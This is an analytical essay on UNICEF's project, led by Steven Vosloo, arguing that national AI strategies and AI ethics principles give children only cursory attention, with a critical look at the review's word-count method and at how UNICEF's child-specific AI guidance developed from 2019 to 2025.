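# Steven Vosloo and UNICEF on the neglect of children in national AI strategies and AI ethics principles

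## Who Steven Vosloo is and what UNICEF set out to examine

In 2020 UNICEF, the United Nations Children's Fund, criticised the way governments were planning for artificial intelligence (AI). According to its project page *AI for children*, most countries' AI strategies and the leading ethical guidelines gave children and their particular needs no more than a "cursory mention", and governments that did mention children mostly focused on preparing them for work in an AI economy. UNICEF concluded that general AI principles hold for children too, but that governments and companies must apply them differently to children, based on the rights children already have under international law.

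Steven Vosloo led the project that produced this critique. His Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Steven Vosloo*, describes him in that role as a digital policy specialist in UNICEF's Office of Global Insight and Policy, the agency's internal think tank, working on AI and child rights, digital literacy and skills. Much of his earlier career was in educational technology. According to *Steven Vosloo*, a profile from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), he led the mobile learning programme at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and was head of mobile at an innovation lab of Pearson South Africa. The profile gives his current post as Digital Foresight and Policy Specialist at UNICEF's Office of Strategy and Evidence – Innocenti. According to the World Economic Forum's *Steven Vosloo*, he is based in Florence and leads on subjects including children and AI, disinformation and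 digital literacy.

In a 2021 UN News interview, *Digital Child's Play*, Vosloo explained why UNICEF took up AI policy. He and his colleagues expected AI to change society and the economy, particularly for coming generations, but found too little about children in national strategies and company guidelines. He said that around a third of people online are children, and that the younger ones often use social media and video platforms that weren't designed for them. Automated systems also affect children who never use them, because public bodies use automated decision-making for welfare payments or a family's housing application.

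### Strategies and principles

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims and plans for developing, using and regulating AI. Canada published the first in 2017. By September 2020, more than 25 others had followed and about 35 were in preparation, according to UNICEF's policy brief reviewing the strategies, *National AI strategies and children* (the 2020 review). Their topics include digital infrastructure, data handling, education, research, jobs, security, regulation and ethics. *Education for AI, not AI for Education*, an academic analysis of 24 strategies, describes them as plans and expectations about how AI will affect different areas of policy, typically with some discussion of social and ethical implications.

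Economic growth was the main motive for most of this activity. UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (draft 1.0, 2020), which makes recommendations to governments and businesses, notes that over 60 countries had released AI policy initiatives of some kind, a wider category than strategies. These initiatives dealt largely with growth and national competitiveness, which probably helps explain why children appear in them as a future workforce.

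A country whose AI strategy ignores children may still protect them by other means, such as laws. Draft 1.0 cites the European Union's data protection regulation, under which children's personal data merit specific protection, and a British code of practice on age-appropriate design for online services, neither of which is an AI strategy. UNICEF's complaint is therefore about what governments planned for AI, and is narrower than a claim that children had no legal protection.

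AI ethics principles are general statements of what AI should respect. Governments, intergovernmental organisations, companies and advocacy groups had written more than 160 sets of them by 2020, according to a report by the UN Secretary-General cited in the draft. The draft's account of their content is based on a mapping by the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet and society. The mapping showed that the documents converged on seven themes: fair treatment without discrimination, privacy, safe and secure systems, transparent decisions that someone can explain, accountability, human control over the technology, and responsible conduct by the professionals who build it. Most also put human rights at their centre.

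There was plenty of agreement on the wording of AI principles, but UNICEF thought that far less was known about how to put them into effect. It extended this point to national AI strategies, citing a separate 2020 review by Global Partners Digital and Stanford University, which found that most strategies mention human rights but very few seriously consider how AI systems affect them. If the strategies gave little attention to anyone's rights, some of the neglect that UNICEF found was not particular to children.

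### Children as holders of rights

These rights come from the Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 UN treaty that UNICEF calls the most widely ratified human rights treaty in history. UNICEF defines a child as any person under 18. That definition covers both a toddler with a talking toy and a seventeen-year-old with a chatbot, so the draft divides childhood into four stages: up to 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and 15 to 18.

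UNICEF sorts children's rights into three groups. Protection covers freedom from discrimination, abuse and exploitation, and privacy, including that of personal data. It also covers access to remedies, meaning a formal way to complain when somebody breaches a right. Provision covers the services, skills and resources a child needs to survive and develop, such as health care, education, information and play. Participation is children's right to express their views on all matters that affect them and to have adults give those views due weight.

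The groups of rights can conflict. A young person at one of UNICEF's workshops in South Africa was undecided about AI for this reason. They wanted privacy but also protection and correct information, and thought a chatbot was a good idea if parents helped with the decisions. The draft acknowledges that it is difficult to balance the rights equally and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

The Convention also requires that a child's best interests be a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. A ministry must therefore give the child's interests great weight, but may still decide against them. The draft has a stronger rule, under which public and private bodies "should always act in the best interests of the child". Suppose a city wants facial recognition cameras near a school for the safety of the general public. Under the Convention's wording, the city must show that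 it took the pupils' interests very seriously, but under the draft's it would have to drop the plan if the cameras were not best for the pupils.

The wording also covers companies. Because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, the source cited for the private sector is the Children's Rights and Business Principles, a set of actions for businesses that Save the Children, the UN Global Compact and UNICEF issued in 2012.

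UNICEF's criticism rests on a distinction between seeing children as holders of rights and seeing them as objects of care. In what UNICEF calls the traditional welfare approach, children have needs and vulnerabilities, and adults look after them. In a rights-based approach, children have dignity, agency and entitlements of their own. Suppose a school buys software to grade its pupils and steer them towards courses. Adults who think only in terms of care will ask whether the software is good for the pupils. If the pupils hold rights, the school should also hear what they think of the software and give them a way to complain about unfair grades. A strategy that promises better schooling through AI may therefore attend to children's care but neglect their rights, which is how UNICEF could report neglect even though it found passages on education in the strategies.

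The distinction persists in recent discussions of children and AI. *ChildAI-Gov (2026)*, a paper on assessing the policies of educational technology companies, reports as a recurring theme that child-focused regulation treats children primarily as objects of protection. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told a meeting in New York in September 2026 that today's children are "often the last to be asked for their views" on AI, as Global Issues reported in *'Ask us first'* (2026). The Convention also remains the usual starting point, and a coalition of governments, UN agencies, technology companies and civil society groups adopted it as such when the coalition launched in Geneva in July 2026, according to allAfrica's *New Coalition Puts Children's Rights At the Centre of the AI Age* (2026). UNICEF is still pressing governments, and its head called for stronger state oversight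 of AI on 1 December 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *UNICEF chief urges tighter AI regulation to protect children* (2026).

### The project from 2019 to 2021

UNICEF brought around 50 experts to New York on 26 and 27 June 2019 for a kick-off workshop. Vosloo gave the opening presentation, "AI and Child's rights policy - It's urgent", with Brent Barron of CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that had published a report on national AI strategies, and Elif Sert of UC Berkeley's law school. The participants listed in UNICEF's *Towards Global Guidance on AI and Child Rights* included Facebook, Google, Microsoft, the children's rights organisation 5Rights Foundation, and the governments of Finland, Sierra Leone and the United Arab Emirates. They discussed in groups how to adapt six draft principles, including data agency, transparency and inclusion, to children.

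By then UNICEF had largely concluded that the gap existed. More than a year before the 2020 review came out, the workshop's announcement already said that most national AI policies and corporate strategies paid little attention to children's rights. UNICEF also openly said that it wrote the review to advocate for children's rights and needs in AI policy. People who expect neglect may be quick to see it in a passage that says little about children, so it matters how the reviewers counted, though none of this makes the finding wrong.

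Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs provided money and technical support. In *Finland helps to safeguard child rights in the digital world*, the ministry said that AI could benefit children's learning, health and security, but it worried about privacy, unequal digital skills and what accumulated data might mean for a child's future. At the second workshop, in Helsinki on 26 November 2019, the Finnish ambassador Jarmo Sareva presented the partnership as part of his country's support for a UN panel on digital cooperation. Vosloo (2019), in *#ai4children workshop recap*, reported that the organisers asked participants to comment on the draft principles from the position of a government or a business. Those represented included the toy maker LEGO, the telecoms company Vodafone and the Children's Commissioner for England.

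Three more expert workshops took place in Bangkok, Cape Town and São Paulo, and the reports from all five are in UNICEF's *AI for children* (2020). Altogether, over 200 people from 39 countries took part. UNICEF also sent a survey to policymakers and experts who could not attend and received 33 responses, including some from Cameroon, Jamaica and Nepal, countries that rarely feature in AI policy.

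UNICEF next consulted children, holding nine workshops in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States during 2020. According to UNICEF's *Adolescent perspectives on artificial intelligence* (2021), 245 people took part. One participant in Brazil said, "Most of the technologies that exist are not made with children in mind," which is close to the project's whole argument.

These consultations are good evidence that the project listened to people outside UNICEF, but much weaker evidence of what children in general think. UNICEF says in a note to draft 1.0 that the children were not a representative sample. They were also adolescents, so nobody under about ten was consulted directly, although younger children are the ones who play with talking toys. The five regional workshops ran in English, which may have kept some experts from taking part. The desk research covered only documents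 in English, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, the languages the authors spoke.

UNICEF released draft 1.0 of its guidance on 16 September 2020 and invited comments until 16 October, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Draft Policy Guidance on AI for Children* (2020). Four people from the centre had contributed to the draft. Vosloo and Penagos report in *Growing Up In An AI World* (2021) that the public consultation received 50 submissions. UNICEF says it launched version 2.0, after pilots with eight organisations, at the *Global Forum on AI for Children*, an online conference it held with Finland on 30 November and 1 December 2021. Version 3.0 followed in 2025.

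### Who wrote what

Vosloo wrote the 2020 review with Melanie Penagos and Kassir. UNICEF lists the three in the order Penagos, Kassir and Vosloo in the notes to draft 1.0. Penagos was a policy officer at UNICEF and managed the project that Vosloo led. She alone signed *What do national AI strategies say about children?* (Penagos, 2020), the article that presented the review to the public on 8 September 2020 and gave its main results in a page.

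Draft 1.0 had four authors, listed in this order: Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden; Klara Pigmans of the organisation ALLAI; Vosloo; and Penagos. An advisory board commented on it, with members from Harvard, the World Economic Forum, the engineering body IEEE and the consultancy PwC, among others. The claim that AI principles are all valid for children but need to be applied differently to them appears in this jointly written text. A notice at the front says the draft's statements are its authors' views and do not necessarily reflect UNICEF's policies or views.

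## What the review of national AI strategies found

For the 2020 review, Penagos, Kassir and Vosloo read published strategies, a method UNICEF calls a literature review. They looked for passages on four subjects: children's quality of life and the services they use, their data and privacy, their AI skills, and their preparation for the workforce. They then counted the words on these subjects in each strategy.

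UNICEF's publications differ on how many strategies the review covered. Penagos gives 20 in her article, while UNICEF gives 19 in draft 1.0 of its guidance. The draft cites a copy of the brief accessed in July 2020, about two months before publication, so the lower count may come from an earlier version with one strategy fewer. That is a guess, but a single strategy would not change the overall findings.

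### The results

One strategy had no meaningful mention of children. Of the rest, "barely a handful" had more than 1,000 words on the four subjects, according to Penagos.

*Children Left Out Of Many National AI Strategies* (2020), a post by the Danish think tank DataEthics.eu, gives some of the country figures: 657 for Finland, 464 for India, 403 for Germany, and zero for Denmark, Canada and France. It calls these "mentions", but they are probably word counts, since UNICEF measured words and a strategy is unlikely to mention children 657 times. If so, even Finland, which funded UNICEF's project, had only a page or two on children.

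The three zeros are hard to reconcile with Penagos's statement that only one strategy lacked a meaningful mention. Perhaps the post's figures come from one of the four subjects rather than the total. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the country figures are better used as illustrations than as results.

According to Penagos, the strategies' references to upholding children's rights were mostly about better access to education and health care. The strategies generally left out protection against discrimination, abuse and exploitation, as well as freedom of expression, freedom of association and access to information. UNICEF also lists privacy among the rights that strategies mentioned.

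Draft 1.0 also quotes the brief's finding that the strategies had even less on the risks of AI systems to children. The brief's example is services that use predictive analytics to make decisions about children's futures. A council might use software to score families for the risk of neglect. A strategy for improving health care and schooling through AI can easily leave out such systems, because children never use them and may not know they exist.

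Penagos also complained that governments wrongly assumed the benefits of AI would reach all children and adults. A plan for AI tutoring does little for a pupil whose school has no internet connection.

### Three meanings of "overlooked"

People who say that AI strategies overlook children may mean that the strategies never mention them, mention them only as pupils and future workers, or mention them without committing the government to anything. The review supports these three claims to very different degrees.

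The review doesn't support the claim that strategies fail to mention children, because by Penagos's count all but one of them did. Yet in July 2026 a large group of child rights and human rights organisations issued a joint statement, 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), saying that children "remain largely absent" from national AI strategies and governance frameworks. Its only cited source for this is UNICEF's 2020 brief, which reported thin passages on children rather than none. Because the brief covered strategies from 2020 or earlier, it can't show what was still true in 2026.

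Penagos reports that when policymakers addressed children specifically, they more often discussed education or the future of work, though health and privacy also came up. This suggests that policymakers saw children mainly as pupils and future workers.

The choice of subjects may also have influenced this result. Two of the four, AI skills and preparation for work, were topics UNICEF thought governments emphasised too much, and none was devoted to discrimination, exploitation or expression. The reviewers evidently noticed while reading that these rights were missing, but that part of the finding rests on their judgement of the texts and not on the word count.

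UNICEF seems to have cared most about commitments. It says the brief aims to draw attention to "the lack of meaningful or directional recommendations regarding children's issues" in most strategies. A commitment matters more than a mention because people can later hold the government to it, but counting words can't establish whether a strategy contains one. The ten-word rule "No company may use a child's data to target advertising" would do more for children than 2,000 words on inspiring young programmers.

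To test the claim about commitments, a reviewer would have to record whether each passage contains a rule, a deadline, a budget or a responsible ministry. Penagos's summary of the results doesn't include this breakdown. The claim may well be right, but it is the reviewers' overall judgement, and readers can't check it against the published word counts.

### Word counts as a measure

The main problem with the method is that it ignores the length of each strategy. Suppose one country publishes a strategy of 10,000 words and another publishes one of 50,000, and each has 1,000 words on children. The two countries get the same score, even though children take up 10% of the first strategy and 2% of the second. If the second country adds 200 words on children, it scores higher than the first, although its share is still only about 2.4%.

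UNICEF declined to compare countries in the brief because the strategies differed so much in length and maturity. But DataEthics.eu compared Denmark's figure of zero with the figures for Germany and India, and concluded that Denmark gave almost no attention to safeguarding children's rights.

UNICEF's caution should also apply to its own headline result, that barely a handful of strategies passed 1,000 words. Without the length of each document, a reader can't tell whether 1,000 words is a little or a lot. The documents also differ in kind. According to *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2020), the review by Global Partners Digital and Stanford, some governments set up a website or allocated some spending and called that a strategy. A low score for a spending plan means less than a low score for a long document with chapters on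 ethics and regulation.

Reporting the percentage of each strategy that is about children would be an improvement, but we still wouldn't know how much is enough. Children are about a third of internet users, but nobody expects a third of a document on research funding and computing infrastructure to be about them.

Preparation for work was one of the four subjects counted, so a strategy with 1,500 words on training schoolchildren for the AI industry would pass the 1,000-word mark even if it had nothing on their rights. The totals therefore probably overstate how much attention governments gave to children's rights. If most strategies fell short even on this generous measure, UNICEF's general conclusion looks fairly safe, whatever the exact numbers.

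### Whether the strategies neglected everyone

A government official could reply to UNICEF that these strategies were vague about everyone's rights, and the review by Global Partners Digital and Stanford gives considerable support to that reply.

Bradley and colleagues set out to analyse every strategy that a state had formally adopted before 1 January 2020 and that they could read in English or in translation. Their final set covered strategies from 29 states, plus regional strategies from the European Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. Global Partners Digital's *GPD and Stanford GDPi publish 2021 edition of report* (2021) puts the number at 25. As with UNICEF's count of 19 or 20, people evidently disagree about what counts as one strategy, and several governments had issued more than one document.

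None of the strategies came from Africa, and only one, Colombia's, came from Latin America. UNICEF drew on much the same set of strategies a few months later, so its findings probably also describe mainly wealthy countries.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, called the typical treatment of human rights in national AI strategies a "polite nod". UNICEF described the treatment of children in much the same way, as a "cursory mention". Almost all the governments acknowledged that they should prevent harm from AI, but few set out how, though their strategies were often quite specific about investing in research and developing talent.

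Bradley and colleagues also recorded which rights the strategies mentioned. The table shows their counts beside UNICEF's account of the rights mentioned in relation to children.

| Right | Strategies naming it for people in general, out of 31 (Bradley and colleagues) | Treatment for children (Penagos; UNICEF) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 14 | Mentioned |
| Equality or non-discrimination | 12 | Generally left out |
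| Effective remedy | 4 | No result given |
| Freedom of thought, expression and access to information | 3 | Generally left out |
| Work | 2 | Discussed as preparation for jobs |

Hardly any government mentioned freedom of expression for anyone, so its absence from the passages on children does not show that children fared worse than adults. Governments treated adults as a workforce too. Bradley and colleagues found that many strategies had a whole section on the future of work but almost never referred to the right to work.

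The neglect of discrimination, by contrast, may be particular to children. Twelve strategies named equality or non-discrimination as a concern for people in general, but UNICEF found that strategies generally did not explore the issue for children. This evidence is only suggestive, because naming a right is easier than exploring it and the two teams did not read exactly the same documents.

The two reviews reached very different results for Denmark. DataEthics.eu reports that the Danish strategy got a zero for children, but Bradley and colleagues singled it out for its specific commitments on human rights. The strategy set out principles such as self-determination, dignity and explainability, then added practical steps, including a data ethics council and clearer legal responsibility for AI. These steps benefit Danish children along with everyone else, but whether they are enough depends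 on whether children need rules of their own.

A weakness in the reply that everyone was neglected is that Bradley and colleagues defined human rights by three documents that do not include the Convention on the Rights of the Child: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two UN covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Their review can show that governments wrote little about rights in general, but it was not designed to test whether children were neglected more or less than others.

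One passage they quote suggests that a government could overlook children even when it was thinking about particular groups. A 2018 Australian strategy lists the groups whose barriers to digital literacy and access most need attention: older people, women, Indigenous Australians, people with disabilities, people in low socio-economic groups, and people in regional and remote areas. The list does not include children. The drafters may have left them out because they assumed that young people are good with technology, but that would not justify the omission.

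A government that leaves a subject out of its strategy isn't necessarily indifferent to it, though. Some experts interviewed by Bradley and colleagues suggested that certain European governments left out human rights because they took them for granted as the basis of all policy. A ministry could say the same about children, whose protection it might regard as a matter for education or data protection law. Bradley and colleagues still thought the omission was a problem. A national strategy is supposed to guide other decisions, and rights it leaves out may be protected unevenly across sectors.

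A fair comparison between groups would apply the same counting rules to the same set of strategies. Reviewers would calculate the share of each document devoted to each group, including children, older people, women, people with disabilities and workers. At least two people would independently sort the passages into commitments and general remarks. The reviewers would also need to estimate how much AI affects each group. If children scored well below the other groups, that would be neglect of children in particular. If every group scored equally low, UNICEF's finding would be part of a wider failure, although UNICEF could still argue that the same lack of attention does more harm to children.

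### Ethics guidelines

UNICEF makes the same complaint about the major AI ethics guidelines, but with much less evidence. It doesn't appear to have published a count or a list of the guidelines it had in mind. It is also unclear which kinds of documents the complaint covers, because Vosloo spoke in his interview with UN News of "corporate policies and guidelines", which are a different group from the major ethical guidelines.

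There are many sets of AI principles, so a claim about most of them needs a sample and a record of what each sampled set contains. The Berkman Klein Center's mapping serves a different purpose because it sorts principles by theme.

The draft's notes contain one example. UNICEF observes that the European Commission's expert group on AI wrote about the well-being of citizens without mentioning children specifically. But another note, on the risks of collecting data about children over many years, refers readers to the same group's policy recommendations.

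The closest thing to a count came three years later from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In *AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing*, Mahomed, Aitken and colleagues (2023) mapped 13 transnational frameworks, which were written by representatives of several countries and were not specific to any one country. They defined frameworks broadly to include binding rules, recommendations, policy briefs and practical tools. They compared each one with the Convention on the Rights of the Child, especially on non-discrimination, best interests, the child's views and exploitation.

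All 13 frameworks mentioned children's rights, but fewer than half focused strongly on them, which the team defined as covering more than 50% of the points it checked. Fewer than half mentioned or recommended a child rights impact assessment, which studies how a policy or product is likely to affect children's rights. Most recommendations were general, and only some frameworks called for binding regulation.

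This seems to support UNICEF, since all the documents mention children's rights but seldom treat them in depth. The finding is hard to apply to AI ethics in general, however, because Mahomed and colleagues were mapping documents where technology and children's rights or well-being meet. Such documents would be expected to mention children's rights, so the figure can't show how often ordinary AI principles do. General documents may well treat those rights even more thinly than documents chosen for their relevance to children, but that is an inference the study didn't measure.

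The frameworks also had different gaps from the national strategies. All of them covered the importance of protecting children from exploitation, which UNICEF found the strategies generally left out, and most gave more space to risks than to benefits. This makes sense if a document's purpose shapes what it covers, since people writing about children's rights start from harm and governments writing about economic growth start from skills.

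The study is not fully independent of UNICEF either. Mahomed and colleagues thank Vosloo for his insights and suggestions, and their team had earlier piloted UNICEF's draft guidance. During that pilot, in 2021, they asked British public sector workers how they dealt with children's rights in their AI projects. Most felt they lacked clear or consistent guidance, and they often said the growing number of AI frameworks made it harder to work out what they were supposed to do.

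## Why general AI principles may not be enough for children

UNICEF did not want to add to the pile of frameworks. In draft 1.0, UNICEF calls the existing AI principles "all valid when children are involved" and says it does not mean to create another set. Its argument for applying them differently to children has four premises:

1. Children use AI systems that nobody designed for them, or feel the effects of such systems.
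2. Children differ from adults in their development, their understanding and their power to get a wrong put right.
3. The same principle therefore requires different things for a child than for an adult.
4. Children also hold rights that general lists of principles leave out.

UNICEF concludes that general frameworks need provisions that set out what governments and companies owe children beyond what they owe every user.

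### Systems that nobody designed for children

In 2020 UNICEF supported the first premise mainly with examples, such as voice assistants and video recommendations. Its *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) now provides figures from household surveys in Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. In each country, UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos questioned a nationally representative sample of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17, and about 1,000 of their parents or caregivers.

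On average, 38% of the children had used AI at least once, compared with 12% of the parents. The share of children ranged from 18% to 50% by country and was higher at ages 15 to 17 (44%) than at 12 to 14 (33%). UNICEF estimates that the 38% represents at least 20 million children. Of the children who had used AI, 60% had used it for homework, 47% to find information, 30% to create or edit images or videos, 24% for translation and 11% for advice about things that worried them.

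The survey question gave ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI, Bing Chat and three image generators as examples of AI. These are products for the general public, so the results support the premise well, although the published figures don't show which product each child used.

Some of the figures are easy to misread. In a press statement, UNICEF (2026) said that many children were adopting AI at rates "more than three times faster" than adults, but the survey compared how many children and parents had ever used AI, not how quickly they adopted it. The statement also said that "1 in 10" children ask AI about their worries, but this is a tenth of the children who had used AI, or roughly 4% of all the children surveyed.

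Children's use of AI is probably higher now than the surveys found. The surveys ended in early 2025, and the question named only generative AI, so children who had met AI only through recommendation algorithms may have answered no. *ChildAI-Gov* cites a survey of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in twenty European countries, of whom about seven in ten used generative AI.

AI can also harm children who never use it. UNICEF estimates that in one year, people used AI to turn images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexually explicit fakes.

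Vosloo and Penagos ask whether readers can imagine any other critical part of children's lives going unregulated, and give food, car seats and toys as contrasts. The car seat illustrates their argument well. An adult seat belt fits a small child badly, so protecting passengers requires separate equipment for children. But car seats and toys are designed for children, while most AI products are for everyone. Food is a closer match, because general hygiene rules protect everyone and stricter rules cover special cases such as infant formula. On that model, children need strong general rules with some additions, rather than a separate system.

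The comparison has two other weaknesses. A regulator can check a toy for parts small enough to choke on, but there is no agreed test for whether a chatbot harms a child's development. "Unregulated" is also too strong, since European data protection law already covered children's data and, as UNICEF noted in draft 1.0, Germany had banned some AI toys. Jasmina Byrne, who headed UNICEF's policy unit, told UN News that AI is neither harmful nor benevolent on its own and that everything depends on how people apply it. If so, regulators will find it easier to write standards for AI toys or AI tutors than for AI in general.

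### How children differ from adults

UNICEF argues in draft 1.0 that children are less able to understand the implications of AI, have fewer ways to make their opinions known, and often lack the advocates and resources to challenge bias or correct errors in their data. Young children may also tell a device too much because they don't yet understand privacy.

Legal scholars at Leiden University argued that UNICEF's draft noted that children are still developing but did not say what their specific vulnerabilities to AI are. In Leiden Law Blog's *Growing up with AI*, which sets out their response, they wrote that many of the draft's points "apply equally to adults".

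The scholars have a point about understanding, since few adults could explain how a recommendation algorithm works. The claim that children have less power than adults is easier to defend. A nine-year-old usually can't go to court without an adult, change schools, or leave a household that the council has flagged as a risk. The adults who should act for the child may also know less about AI than the child does, since few parents in UNICEF's survey had used it.

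Another difficulty is that "children" covers both infants and 17-year-olds, in very different societies. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data privacy, urged UNICEF to account for the diversity of childhoods and the particular risks to marginalised groups. According to UNICEF's *AI policy guidance* (2021), several respondents to the public consultation wanted the same, with explicit recommendations on very young children, children with disabilities, and victims or witnesses of violence.

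This variety is a serious problem for any single rule about what children can understand. It matters less for rules about remedies, because most people under 18 lack full legal capacity whatever their age. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which UNICEF and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child also signed, addresses the age range with the idea of "evolving capacities", which means that children gradually gain the maturity to exercise their rights independently. A company that applied this idea would need different explanations and settings for different ages.

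### What the same principle requires for a child

**Transparency.** For an adult, transparency usually means an explanation of how a system works and why it reached a decision. UNICEF wants explanations for children to use language that suits their age, with animations if necessary, and wants companies to tell children plainly when they are dealing with a machine. It also says that parents who give consent need to know the aims behind a system, and that developers must protect children who don't understand the explanation at all.

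*ChildAI-Gov* offers some evidence that ordinary disclosures fall short for children. Its Newcastle University team scored 57 privacy and AI policies, mostly from educational technology companies, on a ten-point scale. The policies averaged 6.1 on a keyword check for expected transparency terms, but only 3.3 when a language model judged whether a child could understand the disclosures. The team didn't score the policies for adult readers, who might also struggle with them, so the result doesn't show that the problem is particular to children.

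**Privacy.** When a parent consents on behalf of a young child, that consent may not reflect what the child wants later. For example, a mother might let a reading app keep recordings of her six-year-old's voice, but by 13 the child may have her own opinion about them. UNICEF therefore recommends asking for consent again at key stages of development and giving children more control over their data as they mature. In many countries children can consent to data processing from 13, but UNICEF says this does not mean they should be treated as adults.

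**Fairness.** A developer who compares error rates only by sex or ethnicity can miss errors related to age. UNICEF's examples are facial recognition, which matches children's faces less reliably than adults', and medical treatment based on data about adults. Collecting more data about more kinds of children could help, but it conflicts with the advice to collect as little as possible. UNICEF recommends proportionate collection, which leaves developers to decide case by case how much to collect.

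**Safety.** In 2018 the BBC tested two mental health chatbots considered suitable for children, and neither properly handled a child's report of sexual abuse. UNICEF says governments should be willing to halt a practice that harms children even if the same system benefits other groups. Few general safety principles would require this, because they leave open whose safety takes priority.

The case for treating children differently is stronger for fairness and safety, because the same system can work well for adults and badly for children. For transparency and much of privacy, a critic can reasonably reply that stronger rules for all users would do more good. The Leiden scholars thought proper enforcement of data protection law would solve part of the problem for everyone. NORRAG, an education policy network, leaves open whether campaigners should back approaches tailored to children, which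 are largely voluntary, or push for legislation.

General rules protect children even when a company doesn't know their age. If every chatbot collected as little data as possible, a 12-year-old who claimed to be 30 would benefit. But no general rule would make a developer test a system on children's faces or ask parents to renew their consent as their child grows up. Children need both general and child-specific rules, and UNICEF partly accepts this when it recommends that AI policies treat children as the default users.

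That recommendation has a drawback. In July 2026 UNICEF held a workshop for 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. According to UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026), participants warned that stronger guardrails for children could make a shared product less useful or attractive to adults.

### Rights missing from general lists

The common themes that UNICEF cites from the Berkman Klein Center's mapping of AI principles do not include play, education or a child's right to be heard. For example, a school can apply the principle of privacy carefully without giving its pupils a say in which software it buys.

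Four of the nine requirements in UNICEF's draft 1.0 have close counterparts in the general lists of AI principles: fairness, privacy, safety, and transparency with accountability. The other five go beyond those lists. Three concern children's development and well-being, their inclusion, and their preparation for a world with AI. The last two call for governments and businesses to know more about children's rights, and for a supportive environment, including funding and internet access. UNICEF's assurance that it was not writing another set of principles is therefore only partly convincing.

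The Convention on the Rights of the Child already binds states, which could be an argument against repeating these rights in AI policy. According to the UN joint statement, the Convention applies regardless of the technology but does not directly address AI. Ireland's Ombudsman for Children's Office likewise notes in its *AI Policy Spotlight report* (2025) that the UN Committee has no specific guidance on AI, although the Committee's general comment on children's rights in the digital environment can apply to AI.

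The objection is correct that these rights come from the Convention, but the right to be heard doesn't specify when a software buyer should consult pupils or what to do with their answers. Child-specific provisions are worth having when they supply such details, whereas a sentence in an AI strategy saying that AI must respect children's rights adds almost nothing to the Convention.

### Three questions and two cases

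All of UNICEF's requirements apply to an AI system if children interact with it, if it was designed for them, or if it affects them.

The requirements apply even to a general chatbot designed for adults, because children use it and it affects them. The chatbot should tell children that they are talking to a machine and direct them to human help on matters such as bullying or mental health.

Chatbots have become a more pressing concern since 2020. In *Beyond algorithms*, Vosloo and Aptel (2025) point to their global scale, ability to persuade, and proactive, personality-driven behaviour. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) reports growing recognition that conversational AI poses "distinct and heightened risks" for children. The signatories of ITU's joint statement want built-in safeguards against unhealthy emotional attachment.

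A company that treats children differently has to find out which users are children, and it may have to collect a face scan or a credit card number from every user. Participants in UNICEF's industry workshop said many protections depend on age checks, but they had concerns about the checks' privacy, fairness and effectiveness. The UN joint statement limits age checks to cases where they are necessary and proportionate. Companies could reduce the problem by giving all users a basic level of protection and checking ages only for features that are unsuitable for children.

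The software that scores families for the risk of neglect uses welfare, medical and court records. It was designed for caseworkers, and only they use it. It falls within the guidance only under the third question, because its scores may influence whether a child stays at home. The agency doesn't need age checks because it already has the children's dates of birth.

UNICEF warns that agencies often record the underlying data inconsistently, and that a system trained on past cases can reinforce old patterns of discrimination. UNICEF requires a human to make the final decision, the agency to tell children and caregivers that it used AI, and an oversight body to hear appeals. It also reported that one respondent to the consultation feared that child victims or witnesses of violence could remain "trapped in a negative AI-mediated correlation".

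The test covers the welfare system, but it also covers almost everything else. Software that sets a parent's shifts or credit limit affects the children at home, so a payroll program could face the same requirements as a talking toy. UNICEF doesn't say how large an effect must be to count. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* proposes a later check with four questions: whether a child could encounter the system, what happens if one does, what data the system collects about the child, and who is accountable. These questions are better at revealing the consequences, but an agency might decide that no child "encounters" its risk scores and stop at the first question.

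### From nine requirements to ten

UNICEF describes the response to draft 1.0 as overwhelmingly positive, but this is its own summary, and the comments came from people who chose to reply. Respondents wanted help for parents and teachers, attention to the other technologies through which children encounter AI, and incentives for governments to act. The Future of Privacy Forum also asked for practical tools. UNICEF released version 2.0 in 2021, along with guides for parents and teenagers, a roadmap for policymakers and a planning tool for developers.

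Version 3.0 of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, published in December 2025, lists ten requirements, beginning with regulatory frameworks, oversight and compliance. Draft 1.0 had recommended regulation and oversight bodies under the heading of transparency and accountability. The requirement on development and well-being now also includes children's best interests.

The new edition covers AI companions, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, the environmental effects of AI, and its use in armed conflict and cyber operations. It also covers the AI supply chain, including child labour and training data that contains illegal content. A child who works in that supply chain may never use the finished product or appear in its data, so UNICEF's concern now extends beyond users and people subject to automated decisions.

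The critics of draft 1.0 disagreed about how much say children should have. Respondents to the consultation wanted children to initiate and share in decisions instead of merely "being heard", and FPF wanted more recognition of children as active participants in developing AI. The Leiden scholars doubted that children, or even many parents, could assess the risks. Both sides can be right about different tasks. A child may be unable to judge a data retention policy but can still report that a chatbot is frightening.

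Efforts to protect children can also limit their participation. Participants in the industry workshop said that current approaches often focus narrowly on safety, and that bans don't fully account for children's participation and access to information. Media@LSE's *Left out and misrepresented* (2025), which reports on more than 300 digital policies from 35 countries and organisations, found that policymakers almost never consulted children.

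UNICEF also sees a danger in too much restriction at home. In its 2026 survey, children whose parents restricted their online activities were less likely to have used AI, and UNICEF calls this a negative outcome. But these parents presumably wanted less use, and the survey doesn't show that their children were worse off.

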